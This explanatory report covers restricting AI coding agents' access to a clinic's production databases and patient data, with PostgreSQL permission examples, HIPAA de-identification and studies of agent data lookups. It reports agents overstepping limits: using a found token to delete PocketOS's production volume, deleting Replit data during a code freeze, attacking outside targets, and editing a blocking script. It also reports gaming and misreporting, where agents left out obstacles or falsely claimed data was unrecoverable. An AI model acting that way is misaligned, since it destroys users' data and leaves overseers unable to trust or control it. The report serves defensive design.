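The same card reports a more direct test of written instructions, in which OpenAI gave its models deliberately tricky office tasks with and without a written policy on when to ask the user for confirmation. The policy cut Sol's rate of bad outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, but Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%. Astra's rate of leaking data was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. These weren't coding tasks, but the results suggest that instructions help most with a model that often oversteps, and that some errors remain whatever the instructions are.

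The UK's AI Security Institute found a much larger effect from explicit wording. It gave Astra hard cybersecurity exercises in a simulated environment and looked for attacks on outside targets. According to OpenAI, Astra made such attacks in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't specify whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* adds that Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, for instance because the action seemed harmless. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so it could behave differently in real work.

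Newer models haven't been consistently better at this. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI cancelled that model's release partly because it was worse at staying within the limits users set. The GPT-6.2 models came out in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that they scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work.

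The fifth step of the rule sheet, "stop and report", is unreliable if the agent leaves obstacles out of its report. The clinic should therefore also keep the harness's own record of refused actions. The same sheet may work less well after the model changes, so it makes sense to follow Arora and colleagues in retesting the boundaries between the classes at every upgrade.

Clearer wording may not fix all of this, because a model may break a rule it already understands. Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goals, and that the model's internal activity indicates it recognises them as transgressive at the time.

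### The case for written rules, and their limit

Written rules are still worth having because they can include the purpose of a limit, which helps with actions that nobody thought to list. If the file forbids reading the message logs "because they contain patients' names", the agent has a reason to avoid a crash report that contains the same messages.

Written instructions can also cover cases that no setting can. A permission rule can block a command or a file, but it can't detect whether the name in a new test belongs to a real patient the developer mentioned earlier in the chat. An instruction never to use a real patient's details in a test covers that case, if the agent follows it.

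Written limits also require very little, perhaps an afternoon of drafting and a few hundred words in each prompt. Even the small effect on the full OverEager-Bench, if real, would mean about a fifth fewer runs in which the agent oversteps.

An instruction file cannot stop a command that it forbids. If the model requests such a command, the harness runs it unless something else blocks it. That is acceptable for a coding style preference, but not for a hard limit.

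The clinic can check its sheet by asking, for each forbidden action, what would happen if the agent had never read the file. For example, the command that corrects tomorrow's forty reminders would succeed if the agent runs under a developer's login that can write to the live database, so the clinic has only a written request to prevent it. The command would fail if the agent's only login opens the test database.

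## Production systems: no access, read-only access and its gaps

An agent that can log in only to the test database can neither correct nor delete tomorrow's forty reminders. Some organisations will want to give the agent more access because some faults appear only in production. They can choose among four levels of access, listed here from least to most exposure.

| Level | What the agent can reach | What can still go wrong |
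|---|---|---|
| No production access | Code, invented test data and whatever a developer passes on | A developer passes on too much |
| Copy or replica | A second database with the live data in it | The agent reads patient data |
| Read-only login to the live database | The live data itself | The same, plus slow queries and functions that write |
| Supervised writes | The live data and commands that change it | A tired person approves the wrong command |

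### The case for each level

Giving the agent no production access leaves very little to get wrong. Anyone can check the limit in a minute by confirming that a connection from the agent's machine fails. Most repairs, including the one for the late reminders, don't need live data. The main risk is that developers who find the limit too strict will get around it by pasting live rows into the prompt or lending the agent their own login.

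A copy is better for investigating faults that depend on unusual records, such as an appointment from 2019 in a format the clinic no longer uses. The agent can run slow queries on it without holding up the reception desk. It can also try a repair there and show the developer the result before anyone changes the live table. A replica, a second server that continuously receives every change from the live one, stays current but doesn't allow such experiments. Both contain patient data, so the second hard limit rules them out unless the clinic masks the identifying fields or hides them from the agent.

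A read-only login to the live database shows what is happening there now. If the reminder job is stuck because another program has locked a table, the evidence exists only on the live server and disappears when the job resumes. This evidence can include patient data, since the list of running queries may contain a name a receptionist has just searched for.

Supervised writes appeal mostly to operations teams, who respond when systems fail. An outage in a clinic endangers patients because staff can't see who is due or what treatment they need. An agent can compare thousands of log lines with the latest release while the engineer is still logging in. People also delete the wrong thing under pressure. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a support request to the hosting company Railway, describes a database that wouldn't start because two disks were attached in the same place. The customer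 tried to clear the conflict by deleting one disk, but chose the one with the production data.

Railway offers its own agent for this kind of work. According to Abdelwahab's post on the company's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent diagnoses failing deployments, proposes code fixes, and stages destructive operations for the user to review. The post gives no figures on how well this works.

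The operations teams have a strong argument for letting agents diagnose problems, but a much weaker one for letting them make changes. Agents save the most time in diagnosis, which mostly requires reading. A person needs perhaps a minute to read and run a command the agent has drafted, which adds little to an outage that has already lasted half an hour. If the command takes much longer to understand, the person shouldn't approve it in a hurry. There may be a case for a few fixed actions that can't touch data, such as restarting the reminder program, but the owner of the rule sheet would have to allow them in advance.

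The sensible default for the clinic seems to be giving the agent no production access. For faults that can't be diagnosed without live evidence, the clinic could add a very narrow read-only view on a replica.

### Building read-only access in PostgreSQL

PostgreSQL is a widely used open-source database, and its permissions are detailed enough to build such a view. The work has five steps.

1. Create a separate role for the agent. A role is PostgreSQL's term for an account, and a new one can read none of the clinic's tables until someone grants it permission.
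2. Create a view, a saved query that behaves like a table, with only the columns the agent needs.
3. Grant the role permission to read that view and nothing else.
4. Let the role connect to a replica but not to the live server.
5. Limit how long its queries can run and how many rows they can return.

For the late reminders, the commands might look like this:

```sql
CREATE ROLE agent_reader LOGIN;

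CREATE SCHEMA agent_views;
CREATE VIEW agent_views.reminder_delays AS
  SELECT offset_used,
         round(extract(epoch FROM sent_at - due_at) / 60)
           AS minutes_late
  FROM app.reminders
  WHERE sent_at IS NOT NULL
  ORDER BY due_at DESC
  LIMIT 200;

GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA agent_views TO agent_reader;
GRANT SELECT ON agent_views.reminder_delays TO agent_reader;

ALTER ROLE agent_reader SET statement_timeout = '10s';
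ALTER ROLE agent_reader
  SET idle_in_transaction_session_timeout = '30s';
```

The view shows how late each reminder was and which time offset the program used, which is enough to confirm the fault without revealing names, phone numbers or dates. The agent needs no permission on the reminders table itself, because PostgreSQL by default checks the view owner's permissions when it fetches the rows.

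Granting PostgreSQL's built-in role pg_read_all_data is a shortcut to read-only access, but a bad one for an agent in a system that holds health data. PostgreSQL's *Predefined Roles* describes the role as able to read all data, as if it had permission on every table and view. boringSQL's *PostgreSQL predefined roles* contrasts this single grant, which also covers objects that don't exist yet, with grants for individual schemas (named groups of tables). An agent with the role could read every patient's record, including those in tables that developers add later.

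PostgreSQL has no setting that caps the number of rows a role may read, so the 200-row cap is part of the view. If the agent adds its own filter, PostgreSQL applies it after the cap, so the agent can't page back through older reminders.

The time limits are less firm. PostgreSQL's *Client Connection Defaults* describes statement_timeout, which aborts any command that runs too long, and idle_in_transaction_session_timeout, which ends a session that sits idle during a transaction. It advises against setting statement_timeout in the server's main configuration file, because that would affect every session, so the example sets both limits for the agent's role alone. These are only starting values, which an ordinary session can raise. They protect the server from a careless query, but to enforce a limit against an agent that changes the setting, the clinic would need something outside the session,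 such as a scheduled job that ends the role's long-running connections.

*Hot Standby*, the PostgreSQL manual's chapter on querying replicas, lists creating objects and granting permissions among the commands that cannot run on a replica. The clinic therefore has to create the role and the view on the live server, and PostgreSQL copies them to the replica. The agent's role then exists on the live server too, so the clinic must set that server's connection rules to reject connections from that role.

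Replicas also have smaller drawbacks. They lag behind the live server, so a reminder sent a moment ago may be missing. PostgreSQL may also cancel a long query on the replica if it conflicts with a change arriving from the live server, and the agent then has to run it again. A replica is also no substitute for a backup, because it repeats a mistaken deletion almost as soon as it happens.

### Why a read-only session is no boundary

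Teams often try the simpler option of keeping an existing login with write permission and turning on `default_transaction_read_only`, which makes each new transaction read-only. PostgreSQL then refuses ordinary updates. The Build's *All Your GUCs in a Row*, a series on PostgreSQL's settings, recommends this for logins that only produce reports, but describes it as "a guardrail, not a sandbox".

But the session can reverse the setting. According to PostgreSQL's *SET TRANSACTION*, a transaction can override the session's defaults with a single command, SET TRANSACTION READ WRITE. Any agent that can send SQL can send this command. It may well do so without bad intent, because the error it receives mentions a read-only transaction, which suggests the fix. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did something similar when it edited a release script that had blocked it.

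In a 2003 exchange (Chittenden, 2003, *Why READ ONLY transactions?*), the PostgreSQL developer Tom Lane wrote that the read-only transaction setting was not intended as a security measure, and he opposed a proposal to make it one.

Arye (2025), in *Read-only connection mode for AI workflows*, asked PostgreSQL's developers for a read-only connection that an AI agent could not switch back to read-write. When the discussion resumed in March 2026, Bruce Momjian argued that PostgreSQL should have this as a basic feature. Peter Eisentraut objected that "Read-only mode is a transaction property, not an access control system", and said that anyone who wants to restrict access should use or improve the existing permissions. Andrei Lepikhov wrote a small extension, safesession, that keeps a session read-only until it ends, even for an administrator.

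Eisentraut's point seems right for the clinic. A read-only session blocks writes but leaves the login's write permission in place, so writes can be switched back on, which isn't possible with a role that never had that permission. An extension like safesession could still be useful where an organisation can't create a new role, though it doesn't limit what the agent can read.

On a replica, PostgreSQL enforces read-only access by keeping every transaction read-only and rejecting any command that tries to change this.

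### How a query can still change data

A read-only role can sometimes write by calling a function, which is a named piece of code stored in the database. Suppose the clinic's developers wrote a function that cancels an appointment. The command `SELECT cancel_appointment(4471)` looks like a read, and a filter that only checks whether a command starts with `SELECT` would let it through.

PostgreSQL classes a new function as volatile by default, and a volatile function "can do anything, including modifying the database", according to *Function Volatility Categories*. Most functions run with the permissions of whoever calls them, so PostgreSQL would refuse the cancellation if the agent's role can't write to the appointments table. But a developer can mark a function SECURITY DEFINER, which makes it run with the permissions of the user who created it, according to the manual's wording quoted in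 *Documentation bug*. If that user can write to the table, the agent can too by calling the function.

The agent doesn't need a special grant to call the function. Trocinski complains in *Why is EXECUTE granted to PUBLIC for all routines?* that PostgreSQL lets every role run every new function unless someone revokes that permission. The role also needs access to the schema that contains the function, but many applications keep their functions in the `public` schema, which all roles can access by default.

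CYBERTEC's *Abusing SECURITY DEFINER functions in PostgreSQL* recommends revoking the general permission to run all such functions and granting it only to the users who need it. The clinic should first give the reminder program and the booking system their own grants, or they will stop working. The clinic also has to repeat the check whenever someone adds a function.

A replica also blocks the cancellation, because nothing on it can change a table. However, according to PostgreSQL, functions on a replica can still act outside the database, and the dblink module can write to other databases.

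The replica's protection can also end without notice. If the live server fails and the replica takes over as the live database, PostgreSQL keeps existing sessions connected, including the agent's, and allows them to start writing. The narrow role would still prevent the agent from changing the appointments table, which is a good reason to use both measures.

### The control plane gap

Database permissions only control what can be done through the database. The database's files are stored on a volume, a virtual disk that the clinic rents from a hosting provider. The provider has a control plane, an interface for creating, changing and deleting servers and volumes, with its own logins and tokens. When the provider receives a request to delete a volume, it checks the token sent with the request, not the database's roles. An agent with a read-only database login could therefore still delete every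 appointment if it had a cloud token that allowed it to delete the volume.

TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* describes a case from early 2026 in which Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to build a new website on infrastructure shared with a course platform, DataTalks.Club. The agent created duplicate resources by mistake, then deleted the platform's production database while trying to remove them. A read-only database role would not have prevented this, because Grigorev managed the infrastructure with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources from a written description. Keeping the new website in a separate account would have prevented the deletion. Amazon's cloud service restored the data within about a day.

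### The PocketOS deletion

The best-documented case is from PocketOS, whose software car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. The case involved no patient data, but the rental companies depend on those records each morning much as a clinic depends on its appointment list. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* is the founder's account, written about 30 hours after the deletion.

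On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. It deleted a volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's systems, to fix the problem, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

The agent needed a token for this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and hadn't realised that it also allowed deletions. The agent used it to send Railway a single request to delete the volume, and Railway did so in nine seconds without asking for confirmation.

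The volume held the production database. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. A model's account of its own reasons isn't reliable evidence of what caused its behaviour, though this one fits the events. The agent also quoted a standing rule against destructive commands, but the quoted text covers commands in git, the program that manages the code's history, and doesn't mention databases or volumes.

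On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane restored a backup that was three months old, then spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

Railway's dashboard kept deleted volumes for 48 hours so that users could undo a deletion, but its API, which the agent used, did not. Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's connection for agents, which offers a fixed set of tools and leaves no token on the developer's disk. The claim that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong, because an agent that can run any command can still call the provider directly with a token it has found, which is roughly what happened here.

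A separate Railway account for production would have prevented the deletion, as long as no token for that account was stored on the developer's machine. A token limited to managing domains would also have prevented it.

### What happened to the data

The founder's and Railway's accounts of the recovery seem to conflict mostly because they describe different moments. Crane wrote when the newest usable backup was three months old and Railway couldn't say whether it could recover more recent data. Abdelwahab wrote after Railway had recovered the database, and reports that the customer had all its data back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* also reports the recovery.

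They differ more over the backups. Crane cites a line in Railway's documentation saying that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and concludes that these were never real backups. Abdelwahab says the deletion spread to the backups' records, which made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, even for customers who haven't set up their own. The post doesn't specify which copy the company used. Either way, Crane was right in practice, because the customer had no recent backup it could restore by itself that weekend.

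Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, including tokens for a single project, and accepts that Railway's website didn't make the choice clear. Both can be largely right, because the narrower tokens limit where a program can act, but Crane wanted one that limited what it could do.

PocketOS was also lucky. The customer who deleted the wrong disk had made the same kind of request on 13 April, eleven days earlier. A Railway employee replied that such a deletion was immediate and permanent. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to all deletions, including those made by programs.

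The delay doesn't protect against damage inside a database. docrocket-mad (2026), in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, asked Railway for the same help after a command had removed all the tables from a business's live database. According to the accepted answer on the support forum, PocketOS had lost a volume, which Railway could restore, but here the volume was intact and the database had carried out a valid command. Without backups of its own, the customer had to try to piece the data together from the database's internal logs.

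### Separate accounts, delayed deletion and backups

The most useful protection against a misused cloud token is a separate provider account for each environment. Within one account, staging and production may be only labels, which don't restrict a broad token. If production has its own account, even the most powerful staging token can't reach it.

In July 2025, an agent from Replit, a company that builds and hosts apps, deleted the production database of an app belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin during a declared freeze on changes. It then told Lemkin, wrongly, that the data couldn't be restored. Development and production shared one database at the time. Replit then separated them, which would have prevented the deletion. A team that gives an agent the address of its live database "just for testing" recreates the shared setup.

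Many providers also offer deletion protection, a setting that makes the control plane reject requests to delete a database until someone turns the setting off. It works well against mistakes, but an agent whose token can change the setting can get past it with one extra request. Permission to change it should belong to an account the agent can't use. Crane suggests that providers also require confirmation, such as typing the volume's name. An agent could type the name too, so confirmation on a person's phone would be safer.

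A delay before deletion only helps if someone notices the request in time. PocketOS lost its database on a Friday afternoon. At a clinic that closes at weekends, a 48-hour delay starting then could end before staff return on Monday, so a deletion request should alert someone on duty.

Backups are the last resort, and at least one copy should be somewhere that the agent's tokens, and the developer's, can't reach. Railway's *Postgres backups restores* describes three kinds:

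- A volume backup restores the whole disk to a fixed time, but only within the same project and environment.
- Point-in-time recovery archives every change to separate storage, so that a team can go back to the moment just before a mistake.
- A logical dump is an export that can rebuild the database, and the clinic can keep it with a different company.

The clinic should have both point-in-time recovery, which loses the least data, and the dump, which survives the loss of the whole account. The company that stores the dump will hold PHI, so it needs a business associate agreement. Someone should also practise restoring from the dump, because an untested backup may be incomplete.

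Backups help much less when damage goes unnoticed. If an agent moves some appointments by an hour and nobody notices for a week, restoring the old database would discard a week of correct bookings. Staff would have to compare the two versions and repair the records one at a time. This is a reason to deny the agent all write access, however good the backups are.

### Changing the database's structure

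Some repairs need a new column or table, which an agent without production access can't add to the live database itself. Most teams write such changes as migrations, short files that alter the database structure step by step. A migration tool caused the July 2026 deletion of a live database at Supabase, a database hosting service.

The story comes from one developer's Reddit post, which the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) records with a date of 28 July. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report based on that post, gives the fullest retelling. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the database behind a personal website and let it run commands by itself. To compare the database's structure with the project's migration files, the agent used a tool called Prisma.

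For this comparison, Prisma needs a shadow database, a disposable one that it empties and rebuilds from the migration files. The agent gave it the address of the live database instead. Prisma reset all 22 tables, and the site lost its users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared completely because the outdated migration files didn't include them. The developer recovered most of the content from backups and other sources.

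No independent source confirms the agent's part in this, but the mechanism is real. Prisma's *About the shadow database* warns that using the same address for the main and shadow databases might delete all the data. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, azarapersi reports deleting a live business's database at Railway this way, and doesn't mention an agent. There were no backups, and Railway couldn't restore it. Agents from other companies may have caused similar losses. In *Critical Bug Report*, a user of Google's Antigravity describes losing a whole Supabase database while the agent was trying to fix an administrator's access.

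A database login without permission to delete tables would have stopped the reset. Withholding the live database's address from the agent would have stopped it earlier. The task didn't require that address, because Prisma needs a shadow database only for development.

The clinic can let the agent work on the database structure without either risk. The agent writes the migration file on a separate branch and tests it on invented appointments. A second developer reviews it, and the deployment pipeline applies it with a login that the agent never uses. Prisma's *Development and production* explains that the command for this last step, `migrate deploy`, applies pending migrations without resetting the database or using a shadow database. If every change goes through the pipeline, the migration files also stay up to date, unlike in the Supabase case.

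The command doesn't check whether the live structure still matches the files, which it may not if someone has made an emergency repair by hand. It will also run any migration in the files, even one that deletes the appointments table, so the reviewer should look first for commands that remove or overwrite data. If a column must be deleted, the clinic can release code that no longer uses it, wait a few weeks, take a fresh backup, and then delete the column in a separate migration.

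## Keeping patient data out of the agent's view

A read-only role stops the agent from changing appointments, but it doesn't keep them private. If the agent fetches five rows from the live appointments table with that role, it has accessed five patients' records. If another company hosts the model, the clinic has also disclosed those records to that company, even if the agent's answer mentions only a wrong time offset.

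AWS, Amazon's cloud division, describes an agent that helps a caseworker decide whether a health plan should cover a scan. The agent needs to confirm the patient's coverage, but its tool returns the whole record, including the Social Security number, address and claims history. Those details can then end up in the agent's answer, stored memory and step-by-step logs.

Agents also pass sensitive data to the tools they call. In the *ToolMinimize* (2026) tests, the average call contained 5.88 sensitive items, about 3.7 of them unnecessary, and healthcare calls had the highest exposure score. A coding agent could leak a patient's name by pasting an error message that contains it into a web search.

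The safest option is to give the agent a source with no patient data. The clinic could use the database's structure alone, synthetic data, a masked view or de-identified data, but each can fail.

### The structure without the rows

A database's structure, or schema, consists of its tables, their columns and the type of value each column holds. The schema may help the agent diagnose the late reminders. If the column for appointment times has PostgreSQL's type `timestamp without time zone`, the database stores a clock time with no UTC offset. The scheduling code must then supply the offset, so the agent knows which part of the code to read.

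The structure doesn't show what people have typed into the columns. A receptionist may have entered "call daughter first" in the phone number column, and the agent couldn't tell from the structure. The structure can occasionally contain patient data, for example if a developer pasted a real row into a column's description, so someone should read it before the agent does.

### Synthetic patients and invented appointments

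The agent can work with synthetic patient records instead of real ones. Synthea, an open-source program from the research organisation MITRE, is a widely used source. MITRE's *For Patient Data, Synthea Is the "Missing Piece" in Health IT* explains that privacy rules and security concerns make it hard for software developers to get real records.

NIH's *Synthea Synthetic Data Overview* describes how Synthea uses a region's census figures to create people with a realistic mix of age, sex and race. The program then simulates each person from birth to death or the present day, using disease models built from public statistics and care guidelines. No real person's data goes into these models, so the clinic can give the resulting records to any agent.

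Synthea's records are medically plausible, but they don't contain the mistakes that the clinic's staff and software have made. Synthea also simulates each person independently, so its output may well lack three siblings who share their mother's phone number. Such a family could make a reminder program send one message instead of three. The US government's *Synthetic Health Data Generation to Accelerate Patient-Centered Outcomes Research* describes synthetic data as a low-risk source for developers "until real clinical data are available".

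Some other generators learn from real records and can reproduce parts of them. The clinic should treat their output as patient data until someone has tested it.

Three invented appointments are enough to reproduce the late reminders, without a simulated population. Suppose the clinic is in New York, where the clocks went forward on Sunday 8 March 2026, and each reminder should go out at the same clock time on the day before the appointment. The faulty program converts the appointment to universal time, always using the winter offset of five hours, and then subtracts 24 hours.

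| Invented appointment | Reminder due | Sent by the faulty program | Sent after a simple fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday 5 March, 10:00 | Wednesday, 10:00 | 10:00 | 10:00 |
| Sunday 8 March, 10:00 | Saturday, 10:00 | 10:00 | 09:00 |
| Thursday 12 March, 10:00 | Wednesday, 10:00 | 11:00 | 10:00 |

The appointment on 12 March reproduces the fault. The simple fix of using the correct offset for the appointment's date repairs that reminder but makes the one for 8 March an hour early. The night before the 8 March appointment was an hour short, so going back 24 hours lands on 09:00. The agent should therefore go back one calendar day first and then convert to universal time. If the clinic rarely opens on Sundays, its live data might not have revealed this second fault.

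### Masked views

A masked view shows real rows but hides or alters the identifying columns. The view that gives the agent only the time offset and the number of minutes late is an extreme case. Most masked views keep more data, which can still identify people.

According to HHS, data doesn't meet the Safe Harbor standard for de-identification if it includes patients' initials, the last four digits of their Social Security numbers, or codes made by hashing an identifier without a secret key. Hashing turns a value into a code that can't be reversed directly, but someone can hash every possible value and look for a match. There are only ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, and a modern graphics card can hash them all in seconds.

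Columns that look harmless can also identify people when combined. HHS cites an estimate that the combination of date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code is unique for more than half of US residents. With only the year of birth, sex and the first three digits of the ZIP code, the figure drops to about 0.04%.

The clinic should list the columns the agent may see and hide the rest. A masking tool that hides only listed columns will expose any column a developer adds later. It will also let through a name a patient typed into the "reason for visit" box.

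Masking can also hide the fault. If reminders fail only for phone numbers with a country code, replacing every number with Xs removes the evidence. A column that describes each number's format, such as "plus sign and eleven digits", would preserve it.

### De-identified data under HIPAA

Data that meets HIPAA's standard for de-identification is no longer PHI, so the clinic could send it to a model provider without a business associate agreement. eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* gives two ways to meet the standard, Safe Harbor and Expert Determination.

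Under Safe Harbor, the organisation removes 18 kinds of identifier, for the patient and for the patient's relatives, employers and household members.

| Group | Identifiers to remove |
|---|---|
| The person | Names; full-face photographs; biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints and voiceprints |
| Place and time | Areas smaller than a state; all parts of dates except the year, and ages over 89 |
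| Contact details | Phone numbers; fax numbers; email addresses |
| Personal numbers | Social Security numbers; medical record numbers; health plan numbers; account numbers; certificate and licence numbers |
| Belongings | Vehicle identifiers, including number plates; device identifiers and serial numbers |
| Online traces | Web addresses; IP addresses |
| Everything else | Any other unique number, characteristic or code |

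There are small exceptions. The organisation can keep the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover, and it can put everyone aged 90 or over in a single group.

Removing these identifiers isn't always enough, because the organisation must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining data could identify someone. HHS gives the example of a record that lists the patient's occupation as former president of the state university. Another is the record of a patient who gave birth to an unusually large number of children at once, which the press had reported.

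Safe Harbor is a poor fit for the late reminders. It reduces "12 March 2026, 10:00" to "2026", so the agent can no longer tell which appointments came after the clocks changed.

Expert Determination can preserve more detail. A person with suitable statistical knowledge must conclude that the risk of the expected recipient identifying anyone is very small, and must document how they reached that conclusion. HHS sets no numerical threshold and requires no particular degree. The expert will often alter the data first by deleting risky values, making them less precise or replacing them with similar ones. For the clinic, an expert might replace each date with a yes-or-no value showing whether it fell during summer time. Moving each date by a few random days would work badly here because it could move an appointment across the clock change.

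The expert has to consider what other information the recipient could combine with the data, and an agent with web access could find a lot of it. *DIRI* (2024) used language models to match redacted notes from Weill Cornell Medicine to patients in a database, and models have improved a lot since then. Some experts certify data only for a limited time, which seems wise here. HHS describes the remaining risk under either route as very small but not zero.

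HIPAA also allows a limited data set, which excludes names, phone numbers and most other direct identifiers but can keep full dates, towns and ZIP codes. Such a data set would preserve the evidence of the clock change, but it is still PHI. The clinic could share it only under a data use agreement and only for research, public health or health care operations. The second hard limit would still keep it from the agent.

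### Identifiers in free text

HIPAA's standard applies equally to free text, where an identifier can appear anywhere. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of removing identifiers from 100 real cancer notes at Texas Children's Hospital. Two purpose-built tools found 76% and 80% of the identifiers. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, the model with the best overall score, found 96% but missed 211, about two per note.

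Of those 211 misses, 61 were local terms, such as "TCH" for the hospital or the name of one of its buildings. Telling the model to look for such terms reduced the 61 to 13. The people who marked up the notes by hand also missed some PHI. The models removed 414 items that nobody had marked. An expert reviewed 49 of them, and all 49 were PHI.

A tool that removes patient identifiers reliably at one hospital may fail at another. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a trained model that found only 39% of the names in a different hospital's nursing notes, where dictionary-based tools found 97%. Language models can also alter clinically relevant facts while removing identifiers, a problem that *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025) examines.

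If the clinic uses a hosted model to clean its notes, it has to send that model the originals. Palacios and colleagues did this under a business associate agreement that barred the provider from keeping the text. The clinic's coding agent has little need for free text, so the clinic can avoid sending the notes.

### Lookups that leave no trace in the answer

Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026), in *Accessed, never disclosed*, tested whether a clinic could catch unnecessary access to patient data by reading the agent's answers. They ran 374,000 trials with five models, nine clinical tasks and 100 synthetic patient records from Synthea. They replaced the identifiers in these records with canaries, planted fake values that they could search for afterwards.

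Each model had three tools. One returned identifiers, such as the patient's name, phone number and Social Security number, while the others returned clinical information and laboratory results. Five of the nine tasks, such as checking for drug interactions, didn't need identifiers. The other four did, for example to confirm a date of birth. The model first chose which tools to call, then wrote an answer from the results. If it looked up identifiers for a task that didn't need them, and no canary appeared in its answer, the researchers counted that as a silent access.

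The researchers gave the models instructions of four strengths:

1. Gather all available information with every tool.
2. Act as a diagnostic assistant, with no privacy policy.
3. Access identifiers only when strictly necessary.
4. Follow an institutional policy, based on HIPAA's minimum necessary standard, that restricts the identifier tool.

They also worded the requests in seven ways. One was plain, and the other six pressured the model, for instance by claiming an emergency or falsely stating that someone had approved every tool call.

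Three of the models (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen3.6-Plus) made needless lookups however strict the instructions were. Their rates ranged from 13.8% to 96.9% when the instructions demanded the use of every tool, and fell to between 1.3% and 6.7% under the strictest policy. Even then, about 48% to 93% of the needless lookups, depending on the model, left no canary in the answer, so someone who read only the answers would have missed them.

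The fall from 96.9% exaggerates the benefit of a policy, because that starting rate was measured with an instruction to use the identifier tool. Across the other three strengths, the three models made needless lookups in 0.3% to 1.3% of trials with a plain request, but in 43% to 76% when the user falsely claimed approval. This is a serious weakness for a hard limit, because a hurried developer could easily type "this is approved, check whatever you need".

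Claude Opus 4.8 made no needless lookups in 14,000 trials. However, when the instructions allowed access only if strictly necessary, it skipped 15.4% of the 2,000 lookups its tasks required. GPT-5.5 made needless lookups in 20.9% of trials when told to use every tool, in 0.51% with no policy and in none under the two stricter instructions. Lee and colleagues tested these two models with one wording of each request and the other three models with five wordings. The models' reasoning settings also differed, so the study doesn't give a fair ranking. The needless lookups did not clearly improve the answers.

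A vague request can also lead an agent to retrieve more private data than it needs. *OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models 720 requests in eight areas, including healthcare, and counted calls to tools that return private data. The models kept almost exactly to what precise requests needed, but for vague ones they called 2.7 times as many tools as necessary. When the list of permitted tools was longer than the task required, the models used the extra tools roughly in proportion to how many there were. "Find out why reminders are late" is a vague request, so the clinic shouldn't rely on an agent to use only part of a broad permission.

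### Checking a lookup before it runs

Lee and colleagues also tested three checks that approve or block a lookup before any data comes back. They ran each check on the same lookups, which DeepSeek V4 Pro had proposed under the strictest policy. Of these, 1,356 were needless and 3,832 were necessary.

| Check | Needless lookups let through, of 1,356 | Necessary lookups blocked, of 3,832 |
|---|---|---|
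| DeepSeek V4 Pro checks its own proposals | 12 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 checks them | 0 | 22 |
| A fixed rule checks the type of task | 0 | 0 |

All 12 needless lookups that got through came from requests that told the model to ignore privacy constraints. A second model was better at catching these, but using it may mean that a second company also processes the request.

These are close to best-case results. The two models received the same rule the researchers had used to decide which tasks needed identifiers, and the fixed rule used those decisions directly, so it could hardly have been wrong. The study didn't test hostile instructions hidden in the data or what an agent does after a refusal.

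Zhang and colleagues tried a less resource-intensive method, in which the model reviews its planned calls and removes those the request doesn't justify. This cut their measure of unnecessary private data by 43%, but the models also called fewer of the necessary tools (89%, down from 94%). Asking the model only to justify each call made the problem slightly worse. Self-review is useful for reducing access but much too weak to enforce a hard limit.

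Lee and colleagues studied clinical tasks, not coding, and their tools kept identifiers separate from clinical facts. A coding agent with database access often reads whole rows, so it could collect names without looking for them. But the clinic's coding tasks almost never need identifiers, so the clinic can leave out the identifier tool altogether, and a model then has no identifier requests to judge.

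### Total exclusion or a controlled environment

Some organisations would rather let agents see patient data inside an environment covered by a contract, with a log of every access. AWS, which sells the services involved, describes such a design. Its coverage tool returns two fields instead of the whole record, and each tool checks which user is behind a request before releasing any data. The system masks patient data in the logs, deletes the agent's memory after 30 days and asks a person to approve important decisions. It keeps an audit trail for six years in a form that nobody can alter.

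Letting an agent see patient data can be lawful, and some jobs require it. An agent that reviews insurance requests has to know whose request it is reviewing, and Palacios and colleagues had to give the models real notes to find the unmarked identifiers in them. A recorded lookup in an approved system would be much better than a developer pasting live rows into a personal account, where the clinic has no contract or log.

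Those who favour total exclusion can reply that a contract and a log don't stop a needless lookup. The log shows the lookup only after the provider has the data. The clinic also has to keep every part of the design working, including the log masking and each tool's list of fields, which is much harder than checking that an agent has no route to patient data.

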